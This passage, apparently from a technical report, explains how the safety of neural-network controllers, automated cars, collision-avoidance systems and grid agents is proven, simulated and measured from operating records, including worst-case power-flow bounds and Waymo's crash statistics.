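| Buses | Maximum demand | Generator limit: worst in examples | Generator limit: computed worst case | Line limit: worst in examples | Line limit: computed worst case |
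|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 315 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 30 | 283 | 1.7 | 3.6 | 0.6 | 3.1 |
| 39 | 6,254 | 51.9 | 270.6 | 37.2 | 120.0 |
| 57 | 1,251 | 4.2 | 23.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 118 | 4,242 | 149.4 | 997.8 | 15.6 | 510.8 |
| 162 | 7,239 | 228.0 | 1,563.3 | 180.0 | 974.1 |
| 300 | 23,526 | 474.5 | 3,658.5 | 692.7 | 3,449.3 |

On the 118-bus grid, the examples suggested that no line would be more than 16 megawatts over its limit, but the true worst case was at least 30 times that. The generator violation on that grid was almost a quarter of its maximum demand. On the 57-bus grid, the calculation found no demand that would overload any line. Calculating the worst cases took a few minutes on a laptop.

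About half of the worst generator violations occurred at the one generator that makes up any difference between total demand and the network's predictions, because the errors for all the other generators add up there. The worst cases also lay at the edges of the demand range, much as the two-unit network went wrong once demand passed 281 megawatts. The remedy is to train on a wider range than the grid will use. For three of the grids, trimming 8 percentage points from each end of the range cut every worst case by more than 80 per cent.

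The guarantee is incomplete, though. To save time, Venzke and colleagues assumed that any unit that was always on, or always off, in the 100,000 examples would stay that way for every demand. They fixed more than half of the units this way. If one of these units would switch for some demand not in the examples, the real worst case could be larger than the computed one. The calculation also assumes that every line is in service, so it doesn't cover the N-1 criterion.

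Later work has tried to reduce the worst case as well as measure it. In *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Minimising Worst-Case Violations in DC Optimal Power Flow*, Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis (2021) built the known physics of the grid into the training and reported smaller worst-case violations than with ordinary networks. Both studies use a simplified model of the grid, called DC power flow, that holds the voltage constant at every bus. The 2026 competition included 69 questions about networks for the full equations, called AC power flow, with up to 402 inputs. These are harder to verify because they contain sines and cosines, which don't divide into separate on and off cases.

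### Why nobody can prove that a car sees pedestrians

The inputs in both cases are physical quantities, so an engineer can write "an intruder within 400 feet" as an inequality. But a car's camera supplies millions of brightness values, and nobody can write a formula that is true of exactly the images that contain a pedestrian. Such a formula would itself be a perfect pedestrian detector, making the network unnecessary. Without it, "the network detects every pedestrian" cannot be written as a φ, so no verifier can check it, however fast.

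Researchers usually prove only that a network's label for one picture, already labelled by a person, stays the same as long as no pixel changes by more than a small amount. This rules out some of the deliberate tampering discussed earlier. But if a pedestrian in the picture takes one step to the left, many pixels change by much more than that amount, and the proof no longer applies. The proof also depends on the person having labelled the original picture correctly.

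One benchmark in the 2026 competition uses a second network to generate images of a vehicle at a chosen distance ahead, so that a verifier can cover a whole range of distances instead of one picture. However, the proof holds only for images the generator can produce, and nobody has proved that these include everything a real camera might record.

Proofs are therefore most useful after perception has finished, as with the RSS rule for following distance.

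### Requiring proofs for critical infrastructure

Some researchers want AI to be proven safe before it is allowed to control essential services. Dalrymple (2025) argues in *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* that AI could balance grids more efficiently and react to faults within milliseconds, but that "probably safe" isn't good enough for a grid. Tests can cover only a tiny fraction of possible situations, he writes, and a patch for one failure may cause another. For example, a rule against shutting down power plants when demand is high could block a necessary emergency shutdown.

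Dalrymple proposes that experts, with help from AI, write the safety requirements for a particular grid, such as a minimum voltage, as equations. An AI system would then produce a controller and a proof that it meets those requirements, and a separate program would check the proof before anyone switched the controller on. This is an example of what he and others call guaranteed-safe AI, which has three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of what is acceptable in that world, and a verifier that checks whether the system meets the specification.

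Dalrymple wrote the essay while directing a programme to build such tools at ARIA, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The programme has since moved away from grids. *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025) announced that ARIA would no longer fund teams to develop specialised AI for the purpose, because general models were improving so fast that they would probably soon have the necessary skills. By then, Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for the internet connections that power grids and air traffic control now use. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* says that the £59 million programme has dropped a planned call for physical applications and will concentrate on cybersecurity. Nora Ammann now directs the programme, and Dalrymple is its technical adviser.

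ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cybersecurity, not to any difficulty with grids, but software is also easier to model than a grid. Results for conventional software are encouraging. In an American military research programme, verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers, including attacks on a helicopter with people on board. Ammann is more cautious about learned controllers in ARIA's May 2026 programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, writing that it may not be feasible to prove directly that a neural network keeps a power grid stable.

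One proposal is to train a second network to supply a certificate, which is hard to find but much easier to check. The classic example is a Lyapunov function, a quantity that behaves like the height of a ball in a bowl. If it falls at every step the controller takes, the system must settle down, so a checker only needs to confirm that it always falls.

The main objection is that a proof is only as reliable as its model of the world. A correct proof about one of the DC power-flow networks could not rule out a voltage collapse, because that model holds voltage constant. Dalrymple's essay opens with the blackout that hit Spain and Portugal in April 2025, whose causes were still under investigation when he wrote it. If engineers had proved a controller safe the month before, their model might well have left out whatever went wrong.

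Dalrymple accepts that the guarantee holds only while the real grid matches the model, and wants operators to check this continuously with run-time monitors. Ammann adds that as machines take over the search for proofs, people can concentrate on auditing the specifications and assumptions. This is an advantage over testing, where assumptions often go unstated, but people can audit only the assumptions they have noticed. The A321's designers could have proved that its computers would always reject a single faulty sensor, and the proof would still have been correct on the day two sensors froze at the same time. Unlike a proof, a test on a real aircraft or grid can expose something the designers left out of their model.

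## Testing in simulation

Tests on real roads, aircraft and grids are slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous. Engineers therefore run most of their tests in a simulator, a program that calculates how the surroundings respond to the controller. They can repeat an emergency thousands of times without hurting anyone, though the results depend on how closely the simulator matches the real world.

### A campaign from start to finish

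In scenario-based testing, engineers choose a situation and test it on purpose, such as another driver cutting in front of an automated car on a motorway. The alternative is to drive until the situation has come up often enough to show how the car copes. Engineers take scenarios from hazard analysis, crash reports and recordings of ordinary traffic.

For a cut-in, the engineers then vary the gap, the difference in speed, the sideways speed and how slippery the road is. Ten values of each give 10,000 versions. The simulator runs the driving software through all of them and records whether the cars collided and either how hard they hit or how close they came. In some versions no driver could stop in time, so the company compares the results with a reference driver instead of expecting the software to avoid every collision.

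Testing an even spread of values shows where the software fails, but not how often it will fail in traffic, because a five-metre gap on ice counts as much as a thirty-metre gap on a dry road. To estimate a frequency, engineers must sample each version of a scenario in proportion to how often it occurs on real roads. If they can run only a few hundred tests, that sample may contain hardly any dangerous cases. *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems* (Qian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that picks cases from a very large study of everyday driving so that the selection resembles ordinary traffic but still covers high-risk situations.

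Finally, the company has to check the simulator itself, for example by repeating twenty of the versions on a closed track with a soft dummy car. If the real car needs 38 metres to stop on a wet surface and the simulated one needs 33, the simulated car's near misses might be collisions in reality.

Most campaigns combine several kinds of test.

| Kind of test | What is real | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
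| Replayed log | Camera and radar recordings from an earlier drive | The recording can't react. If the new software brakes earlier than the car did that day, the next image still comes from the old position |
| Synthetic scene | The driving software | Simulated drivers and images may differ from real ones |
| Hardware in the loop | The control computer, relay or brake unit, connected to a simulator | It runs no faster than real time |
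| Closed track | The whole car and the road surface | There is time for few runs, and only of situations that are safe to stage |

Scripted flight tests are aviation's equivalent of closed-track tests for cars. According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), cost, schedule and safety limit these tests to a few encounters in which the aircraft can stay safely apart throughout. They therefore leave out the closest encounters, which matter most for a collision-avoidance system.

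### How many runs a rare failure takes

If a controller fails with probability p in each run, n random runs should produce about np failures, and chance will typically move that count up or down by √(np). The relative error is therefore

√(np) / np = 1 / √(np).

For an error of 10 per cent, np, the expected number of failures, must be 100. If the controller fails once in a million runs, that takes 100 million runs. About a third of test campaigns of that size would still miss the true rate by more than 10 per cent. Being 95 per cent confident of coming within 10 per cent takes about 380 million runs. At one second per run, 100 million runs would occupy 1,000 processors for 28 hours. The company may have to repeat them whenever it changes the software.

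Importance sampling gets the same estimate from far fewer runs. Engineers make dangerous events common in the simulator and then correct for having done so. Let P(x) be the probability of a particular run x in real traffic and q(x) its probability in the altered simulator. A crash counts as P(x)/q(x) instead of 1, so

estimated crash rate = (1/n) × Σ I(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ),

where I(xᵢ) is 1 if run i ends in a crash and 0 if it doesn't.

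In a simplified example, a car crashes only if the car ahead brakes violently, which happens in one run in 10,000, and a driver in the next lane independently cuts in, which happens in one run in 100. The true crash rate is therefore one in a million. Engineers make each event happen in half of all runs, so a quarter of the runs end in a crash. To correct for this, they weight each crash by (0.0001 / 0.5) × (0.01 / 0.5) = 0.000004. The weighted average over all runs is a quarter of that, which equals the true rate. Estimating the rate with an error of 10 per cent then takes 300 runs instead of 100 million.

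The method works this well only if the engineers already know roughly what causes crashes. Suppose low sun causes a second kind of crash, also once in a million runs, and the altered simulator leaves low sun as rare as before. Three hundred runs will almost certainly contain no crash of this kind. The engineers will report a rate of one in a million when the true rate is two in a million, and their calculated error will still be about 10 per cent.

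Long runs are also difficult because a run's weight is the product of the weights at every step. After a few hundred steps, some runs can weigh billions of times more than others, so the estimate depends on a handful of them. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* says that many methods have therefore handled only short scenes with few other road users.

### Accelerated driving tests

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, March 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues reduced this problem by altering the traffic as little as possible. The simulated cars around the test car normally behave like recorded human drivers. At selected moments, a neural network sets the probability that one of them does something dangerous, such as cutting in. At all other moments the cars behave normally, so the weight is 1. Ordinary driving contains almost no information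 about crashes, so the researchers trained the network only on critical moments, discarding more than 99 per cent of the time steps.

On a simulated two-lane motorway with ordinary traffic, the test car crashed about 1.6 times in 10 million runs of 400 metres, and estimating that rate to within 30 per cent took about 190 million runs. In the altered traffic, the car crashed about three times in a thousand runs. With the weights correcting for the alteration, 91,000 runs were enough to estimate the ordinary rate to the same precision. The team then tested a real car on two tracks in virtual traffic. The estimates settled after 156 runs on one track and 117 on the other, while ordinary traffic would have needed more than 20 million runs on each.

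Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning that the estimates match the simulated ordinary traffic on average. The estimates don't account for anything real drivers do that this traffic model leaves out. The study varied the roads and the other vehicles but not the weather. Because the other cars on the tracks were virtual, the results provide little evidence about whether the car's sensors would detect real ones. One variant of the training method underestimated the crash rate, which shows that a poorly chosen set of dangerous events can make a car look safer than it is.

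### Searching for the likeliest failure

Engineers who want to fix a controller need examples of how it fails as well as a failure rate. Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to find them. A search program controls the random events in a simulator and earns

reward = Σ log(probability of each step) + a bonus for a failure, or − the closest distance if there is none.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the program gets the highest reward by finding the most likely route to a failure. The distance term guides it towards near misses until it finds a failure. Without the probabilities, the program could make another aircraft swerve violently at the last second every time, and engineers would learn nothing useful.

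*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) applied this to prototypes of ACAS X, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The version tested is related to ACAS Xu, the subject of the proofs described earlier, but it contains no neural network, and only the tester learns. The researchers counted a near-collision when two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

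The search found near-collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft. The encounters were dangerous from the start and the program chose how they continued, so this figure is not a failure rate. In several encounters, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds a pilot takes to respond, so the aircraft told to climb was by then the lower one and climbed towards the other.

With three aircraft, the search found near-collisions in 25 of 100 encounters. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, and in some of these encounters every aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two. All three then got the same vertical instruction and gained no separation. The developers already knew about this flaw and were working on it.

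The team also ran ACAS X alongside TCAS, the older system it was designed to replace, and searched for encounters in which only one of them failed. From 2,700 starting positions, the search found 10 in which only ACAS X failed and 22 in which only TCAS did. In some of the 10, ACAS X had warned the pilots later than TCAS, which it does to avoid needless alerts. ACAS X was also safer overall in random simulations, with 17 to 54 per cent fewer near-collisions than TCAS, depending on the set of encounters.

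The simulator used perfect sensors and pilots who always obeyed ACAS X after a fixed delay, so real crews could get into trouble in ways the search never tried. It also left out the early traffic alerts that help pilots avoid sudden manoeuvres, which made some of the failures look more likely than they are. When the search found nothing, Lee and colleagues couldn't tell whether the encounter was safe or the search had missed a failure.

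### Simulators that are themselves trained

Programmers have traditionally built the roads, vehicles and sensor models in a driving simulator by hand. Several developers now use a learned world model, which is a neural network trained on driving video. It generates the next camera images from recent ones and the car's next planned movement. The driving software responds with a new plan, and the cycle repeats. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) connects such a model to driving software and a traffic simulator, and *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) describes feeding generated views to Xiaomi's driving system.

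Unlike replayed logs and most synthetic scenes, a world model can supply images that are both realistic and responsive to what the car does. *ZYT-World* (2026) adds that tests without this feedback can't show how small driving errors build up. Its model produces images for seven cameras four times a second on two graphics processors.

A world model used as a simulator is itself a learned component, which makes it harder to validate. *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) points out that engineers can check a conventional simulator against physics and measure its error, but have no recording to compare with an invented future. World models also train mostly on ordinary human driving, so they have few examples of a car drifting towards the kerb or braking for no reason, which a test of faulty software needs to simulate.

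Researchers compared two openly available models, Vista and Epona, on 400 clips in which the car received a command such as "turn left". Vista's video looked more like real footage by the standard measures, but it showed the right manoeuvre in only 33 per cent of clips, compared with 54 per cent for Epona and 12.5 per cent for guessing. A company that chose between them by picture quality would therefore have picked the worse one for testing. On average, Vista's path stayed within half a lane's width of the commanded path for 1.6 seconds and Epona's for 3.2. A car braking hard from 100 km/h takes about 3.5 seconds to stop, so neither model was reliable for the length of one emergency stop. A comparison of two models can't show how often the more realistic simulator is worse at following commands. This one was also slightly uneven, because the researchers generated Epona's video themselves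 but scored Vista on video released by an existing benchmark.

Oefinger and colleagues propose five levels of evidence:

| Level | What the developer must show about the world model |
|---|---|
| 0 | It produces coherent video |
| 1 | Its video changes with the car's actions |
| 2 | It is accurate within stated conditions and for a stated time, and it rejects anything else |
| 3 | Engineers can tell its failures from those of the driving software |
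| 4 | Results in the simulator match results on the road |

Only level 4 would count as evidence of safety. The tests on Vista and Epona covered levels 0 and 1, and the time limit in level 2.

*Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) reports two checks of its own simulator. In the first, a car that followed the recorded human route got through all 90 test events. In the second, driving software planned almost the same path from generated images as from the originals, with a median difference of 0.15 metres four seconds ahead. Both checks stay close to recorded drives, so they provide less evidence about what the model generates when the software drives differently. The other road users in the simulator also follow their recorded paths whatever the car does.

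### Competitions to run a simulated grid

Grid researchers use simulators to train controllers as well as to test them. RTE, the French transmission operator, and its partners have organised competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network since 2019. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the 2020 edition. Each team submitted a program, called an agent, to run a simulated grid for a week in five-minute steps. The agent could redirect power cheaply by changing how lines connect inside substations, or it could change how much power generators produce, which costs more. It had over 70,000 possible switching actions. Lines that stayed overloaded too long disconnected themselves, and the run ended as soon as any customer lost power.

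The organisers averaged each agent's score over 24 test weeks. An agent scored −100 for an immediate blackout, 0 for lasting as long as a program that did nothing, and 80 for finishing the week. It could earn up to 20 more points by reducing operating costs. In one track, an opponent program disconnected heavily loaded lines at random times. In the other, the share of renewable energy varied.

A team from the technology company Baidu, with no background in power systems, won both tracks with scores of 59 and 51. The organisers' rule-based program scored about 25 on the first track. But the runner-up on the second track scored 49 without learning, by simulating actions from a list of 200 and choosing among them. The learning agents also simulated their preferred actions before taking them, so much of the improvement over the organisers' program may have come from simulating actions first.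 In *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a learning agent still counts as good if it comes close to a simple program that simulates each option one step ahead.

On the first track, there were 9 weeks out of 24 that no agent finished, nearly all of them in winter, when demand was high. On the second track, there were 7, all with large shares of renewable energy. No agent earned the points for lower costs either. Baidu had rewarded its agent only for keeping the grid running, so training did not encourage it to save money, a mild case of reward misspecification. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Power Network Topology Control* (2023) reports that even the best agents still failed more than 30 per cent of the competitions' test scenarios. The experiments in *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026) use a simulated grid of just 14 substations, the size used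 in the first competition.

When voltage on a power grid falls dangerously low, a conventional relay waits for a set time and then disconnects a fixed share of customers. Zhang, Yue and Wang (2021), in *Adaptive Load Shedding for Grid Emergency Control via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to adapt its response to how the voltage recovers. They report that it acted sooner and more effectively than the relay, but only in simulation.

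As of autumn 2026, no transmission operator appears to have publicly reported letting an agent of either kind control a live grid on its own. Marot and colleagues expected the technology to lead to assistants for control-room staff, not to autonomous control. *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* (Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues, 2021) reports that these staff are traditionally reluctant to accept new tools and want to be able to take manual control if one malfunctions. An agent that advises on switching could meet that condition, but staff would have no time to step in if an agent disconnected customers within a second or two.

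The competitions also let agents try actions in a model of the same grid that determined their scores. The agents didn't know future demand, but their model of the equipment was right, an advantage they couldn't count on in a real control room.

### Solar plants that did not match their models

Before a large solar plant connects to the grid, its owner gives planners a computer model of it. The planners simulate faults, such as a short circuit on a nearby line, and check that the plant can "ride through" them, meaning that it keeps supplying power while relays isolate the fault. Its ability to do so depends on its inverters, which use conventional software to convert direct current from the panels into alternating current.

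On 9 May 2021, a fault occurred on the Texas grid near Odessa, and the relays cleared it normally. NERC's *May June 2021 Odessa Disturbance* reports that solar plants, some as far as 200 miles from the fault, still cut their output by more than 1,100 megawatts in total. It happened again in the same area in June 2022, involving about 1,700 megawatts of solar plants.

*Why Aren’t We Predicting Large-Scale Disturbances?*, by ESIG, an association of grid engineers, reports that none of the models of the plants in the 2022 event could reproduce the plants' behavior. These included both the simplified models that planners use to study a whole grid and the detailed ones that follow the voltage within each cycle. The planners' software could have solved its equations perfectly and still given the wrong answer, because the equations described plants that would keep running through the fault.

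Errors like this undermine the N-1 criterion. A study might show that the grid can survive a fault on any single line, but if the same fault also causes distant solar plants to cut their output, the grid loses far more power than the study assumed. A reinforcement-learning agent trained on these models would never have encountered such a loss in training, and a test in the same simulator wouldn't have revealed the gap.

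Engineers can test a model of a power plant by feeding it the voltage measured during a disturbance and comparing the output it calculates with what the plant produced. This test can't show how the plant would respond to a different kind of fault, so planners also need to know the plant's actual settings. ESIG wants plant owners to get detailed information from manufacturers about how their equipment operates and what disturbances it can ride through.

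NERC first responded with recommendations, and its working group set out follow-up actions in *Odessa Disturbance Follow-Up* (2021), eight months before the second event. In October 2023 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees NERC, ordered it to write mandatory standards for solar, wind and battery plants, covering ride-through and model validation, with deadlines running to November 2026. In May 2025 NERC also issued an alert at its highest level, listing essential actions on the plants' performance and modeling.

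## What operating records can show

Simulators can mislead because they are models of the world, as the solar plants near Odessa showed. Records of real driving and flying don't have this weakness. But serious failures are rare, so even a long record may contain too few of them to show how safe a machine is.

### Counting miles without a failure

Suppose a car has the same small chance R of a failure in every mile, whatever happened in earlier miles. The chance that it drives n miles without a failure is

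(1 − R)ⁿ ≈ e^(−Rn).

To claim with confidence C that the failure rate is below R, engineers need a clean record so long that a car with rate R would achieve it with a probability of only 1 − C. Setting e^(−Rn) equal to 1 − C gives the zero-failure rule:

n = −ln(1 − C) / R

The value of −ln(1 − C) is 4.6 at 99 per cent confidence, the level used earlier for neural networks, and about 3 at 95 per cent. A company that wants to show fewer than one failure per million miles with 95 per cent confidence must therefore drive about 3 million miles without a failure.

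*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, applied this rule to deaths on American roads. In 2013, 32,719 people died in nearly 3 trillion miles of driving, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. Showing that automated cars are no worse takes 3.0 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years. One death along the way raises the distance to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 578 million.

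A record with no failures gives only an upper limit on the failure rate. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how many miles of driving are needed to measure the rate or to show that it is lower than that of human drivers.

| What the miles must show, with 95 per cent confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human one, if no failure happens | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
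| The rate itself, to within 20 per cent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20 per cent below the human one (80 per cent chance of detecting this) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The distance in the last row depends heavily on the size of the improvement. If automated cars had only 5 per cent fewer deaths, detecting the difference would take 215 billion miles. Large reductions in common events, such as injuries, are much easier to show.

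Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety by test-driving before release. At the time, the Google fleet that later became Waymo had driven about 1.3 million miles in six years. In June 2026, Waymo (2026) reported driving more than 4 million miles every week. The fleet can now cover distances that once seemed impractical, but it does so while already in public service.

In a mailing-list message, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a co-author of a reply to Kalra and Paddock objects that any developer would take precautions that justify some confidence in a car before it drives a mile. The writer thinks it is more useful to ask how much the miles add to that confidence, but accepts that strong claims remain hard to prove.

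### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation's limit for catastrophic failures is one per billion flight hours. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a system meets it would take 3 billion flight hours without such a failure, or 342 years for a thousand aircraft flying day and night. The 240 million hours that Boeing counted for the 737 could show, at best, that a failure happens less than once in 80 million hours.

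In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered software with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait 114 years on average for the first failure. Butler and Finelli then examined possible shortcuts.

One way to estimate a program's reliability is to extrapolate from debugging. In an earlier experiment, a program's chance of failing on any given input fell from 98 per cent to 0.08 per cent between the first bug fix and the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes. But finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

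Another shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let the versions vote. As with the two airspeed channels described earlier, this works well only if failures are independent, but programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. When Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of one program, the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Suppose two versions fail together once in 10 million hours, but would do so only once in 10 billion if they were independent. A century of testing would have a 92 per cent chance of showing no joint failure, and engineers might wrongly conclude that the versions were independent.

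Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, used Bayesian reasoning, which combines the record with what an assessor believed beforehand. If the assessor starts with no opinion, the chance that software with t₀ hours of clean running will survive another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of running another 1,000 without one is one half, and the chance of running another million is about one in a thousand. An assessor who already had good reasons for confidence can be more optimistic. Littlewood and Strigini considered several such reasons, including proofs and the success of similar products, and judged that even together they were not enough for the strictest requirements.

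These arguments show only that nobody can demonstrate such a low failure rate by testing. Aircraft software may still be safe, and regulators have approved aircraft without that demonstration. *Design for Validation* quotes Brian Perry, then head of avionics at Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, admitting that the authority could not fully verify the Airbus A320's software.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini found that their earlier conclusion still held. Faster computers allow much longer simulated tests, but engineers then have to trust the simulator and the program that checks the answers. They also objected to people citing such arguments to defend certification without a demonstrated failure rate. In their view, if nobody can show that a target has been met, society should decide openly whether to accept the remaining risk.

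### Waymo's crash record

Cars are easier to assess because injuries on the road are much more common than catastrophic failures in the air. Through June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The table compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

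| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% | 85–97% |
| Cyclist injured | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |

Waymo shows its own intervals as error bars on charts. The intervals in the table are approximations, calculated by applying Waymo's method for crash rates (an exact Poisson calculation) to these counts and treating the human benchmark as exact.

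The improvement varies by type of crash. Human drivers would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, and Waymo had 15. Human drivers would have had 169 rear-end injury crashes, and Waymo had 88. A robotaxi can do less to prevent a rear-end crash when the driver behind it fails to stop.

Waymo builds the benchmark from state records of miles driven and police-reported crashes in the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles on the types of road its robotaxis use, and leaves out freeways. It counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each car has crashed after 100 miles. A fleet's record is a count of its own crashed cars, so comparing it with human crashes per mile would make the fleet look almost twice as bad.

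Waymo then adjusts the human benchmark for where its cars drive. Suppose human drivers have 2 injury crashes per million miles in the suburbs and 8 downtown. If they do 80 per cent of their driving in the suburbs, their average is 3.2. But if the robotaxis do 60 per cent of their driving downtown, the fair benchmark is 5.6.

Waymo corrects its human benchmark for injury crashes to include those that nobody reports to the police, which NHTSA estimates at 32 per cent of injury crashes. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent instead of 82 per cent. Waymo does not correct the benchmarks for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes human drivers look somewhat safer than they are.

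Errors in the benchmark are unlikely to explain the whole difference. Waymo had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for the benchmark, so the benchmark would have to be more than five times too high for the advantage to disappear. Comparisons between cities are more sensitive to these errors, because Waymo's injury rate varied only from 0.52 to 0.86 across its five areas, while the benchmark ranged from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. The benchmark also doesn't adjust for time of day, and it includes drunk drivers and old cars.

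Insurance claims provide a check that doesn't rely on police reports. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall. Compared with people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021, the reductions were 86 and 90 per cent, so newer cars account for little of the difference.

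Waymo takes its crash counts from reports that NHTSA requires, and publishes the data so others can repeat the calculation. In a comment Waymo published in June, Carol Flannagan of the University of Michigan's transportation research institute said the consistency across locations supports the conclusions. Waymo's employees developed the benchmark in peer-reviewed papers. These checks make the result more credible, though Waymo took part in all of them.

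### Why 271 million miles do not settle the question

Waymo's cars had driven nearly 275 million miles by June and have presumably passed that mark since, but their record doesn't show that they cause fewer deaths than human drivers do.

The zero-failure rule requires a record without a death, but Waymo doesn't publish a separate count of fatal crashes. Its count of serious-injury crashes includes deaths, so at most three of the crashes in the table were fatal. The serious-injury count leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the robotaxi and those for which Waymo had not yet obtained a police report. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to compare fatal crashes meaningfully. The national death rate would also be the wrong benchmark, because it includes freeways, motorcycles and heavy lorries.

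The rule also assumes that the rate R stays the same, but Waymo combines miles driven by many software releases. An update might make the car safer or introduce a dangerous fault. Suppose the latest release had driven 20 million miles without a death. By itself, that would show only that the rate was below 15 deaths per 100 million miles, which is 14 times the human rate.

Ignoring all earlier releases is probably too strict, since a new release may share most of its software with the old one. Waymo argues that dividing the record would weaken the statistics, and points out that researchers often pool several manufacturers' cars when studying a technology such as automatic braking. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes methods that give credit for earlier driving when assessors have reason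 to believe a change was an improvement. It also describes expanding a fleet in stages and making only short-term predictions at each stage. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, 10 million clean miles give a 91 per cent chance that the next million will be clean too.

When a fleet moves into a new city, it may have driven too few miles there to show whether it is safer than human drivers. Waymo had no serious-injury crashes in 8.6 million miles in Atlanta, which it reports as a 100 per cent reduction. Human drivers would have had about 1.9 over the same distance. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have a 15 per cent chance of having none, so the result could easily be luck. Waymo also had none in Los Angeles, where human drivers would have had about 10. That is much stronger evidence that Waymo is safer.

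### Tesla's mileage claims

Tesla claims that its Full Self-Driving software has nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter published by Brad Munchen, disputes this, arguing that Tesla's methods understate crashes and that the cars' miles per collision have recently fallen.

Tesla's figures, like the data behind Lemonade's insurance discount, describe human drivers using a driver-assistance system, one that NHTSA has investigated. The driver may prevent a crash by taking over, and may choose not to use the system on difficult roads. More miles of this kind can't show how safe the software would be without a driver.

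The mix of roads also affects crash rates. Tesla's reports show that non-highway driving rose from 36 per cent of the system's miles in November 2025 to 42 per cent in October 2026. Suppose the software and human drivers both crash once per 5 million miles on highways and once per million miles on other roads. If non-highway driving makes up 42 per cent of the software's miles and 70 per cent of human drivers' miles, the software will have 29 per cent fewer crashes per mile overall without being safer on either kind of road. A fair comparison must treat the two kinds of road separately.

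The changing mix can also make the software seem to be getting worse. With the same assumed rates, the shift from 36 to 42 per cent would raise the average crash rate by about 10 per cent. Motorhead reports 950 airbag crashes involving Tesla driver assistance from January to September 2026, more than twice as many as a year earlier. Miles driven also grew, so this increase alone doesn't show that driving became more dangerous. Motorhead says crashes rose faster than miles, but the changing mix of roads could explain some of the difference.

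Tesla's driverless robotaxis would be a better comparison with Waymo's, but their record is short. They had 24 crashes in nearly 2 million miles through September 2026, including at least one with an injury. Companies must report even minor contact, so this total isn't comparable with human crashes reported to the police. If there was only one injury crash, the 95 per cent interval for the injury-crash rate runs from about 0.01 to 2.8 per million miles. Waymo's rate of 0.67 is well inside that range, so the record can't show which company's cars are safer.

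Operating records can also leave it unclear who was driving. Motorhead found five Tesla robotaxi crashes in which a remote human was driving, although Tesla had reported its automated system as engaged. Counting these as software crashes would overstate how often the software crashes by itself, but leaving them out would hide times when it could not continue without help.

### What an average can hide

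The average failure rate can fall while one dangerous behaviour persists. Developers usually find common faults first. Removing them lowers the rate quickly, but rare faults remain. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. In a fleet of 5,000 machines running continuously, such a fault would appear about once a year.

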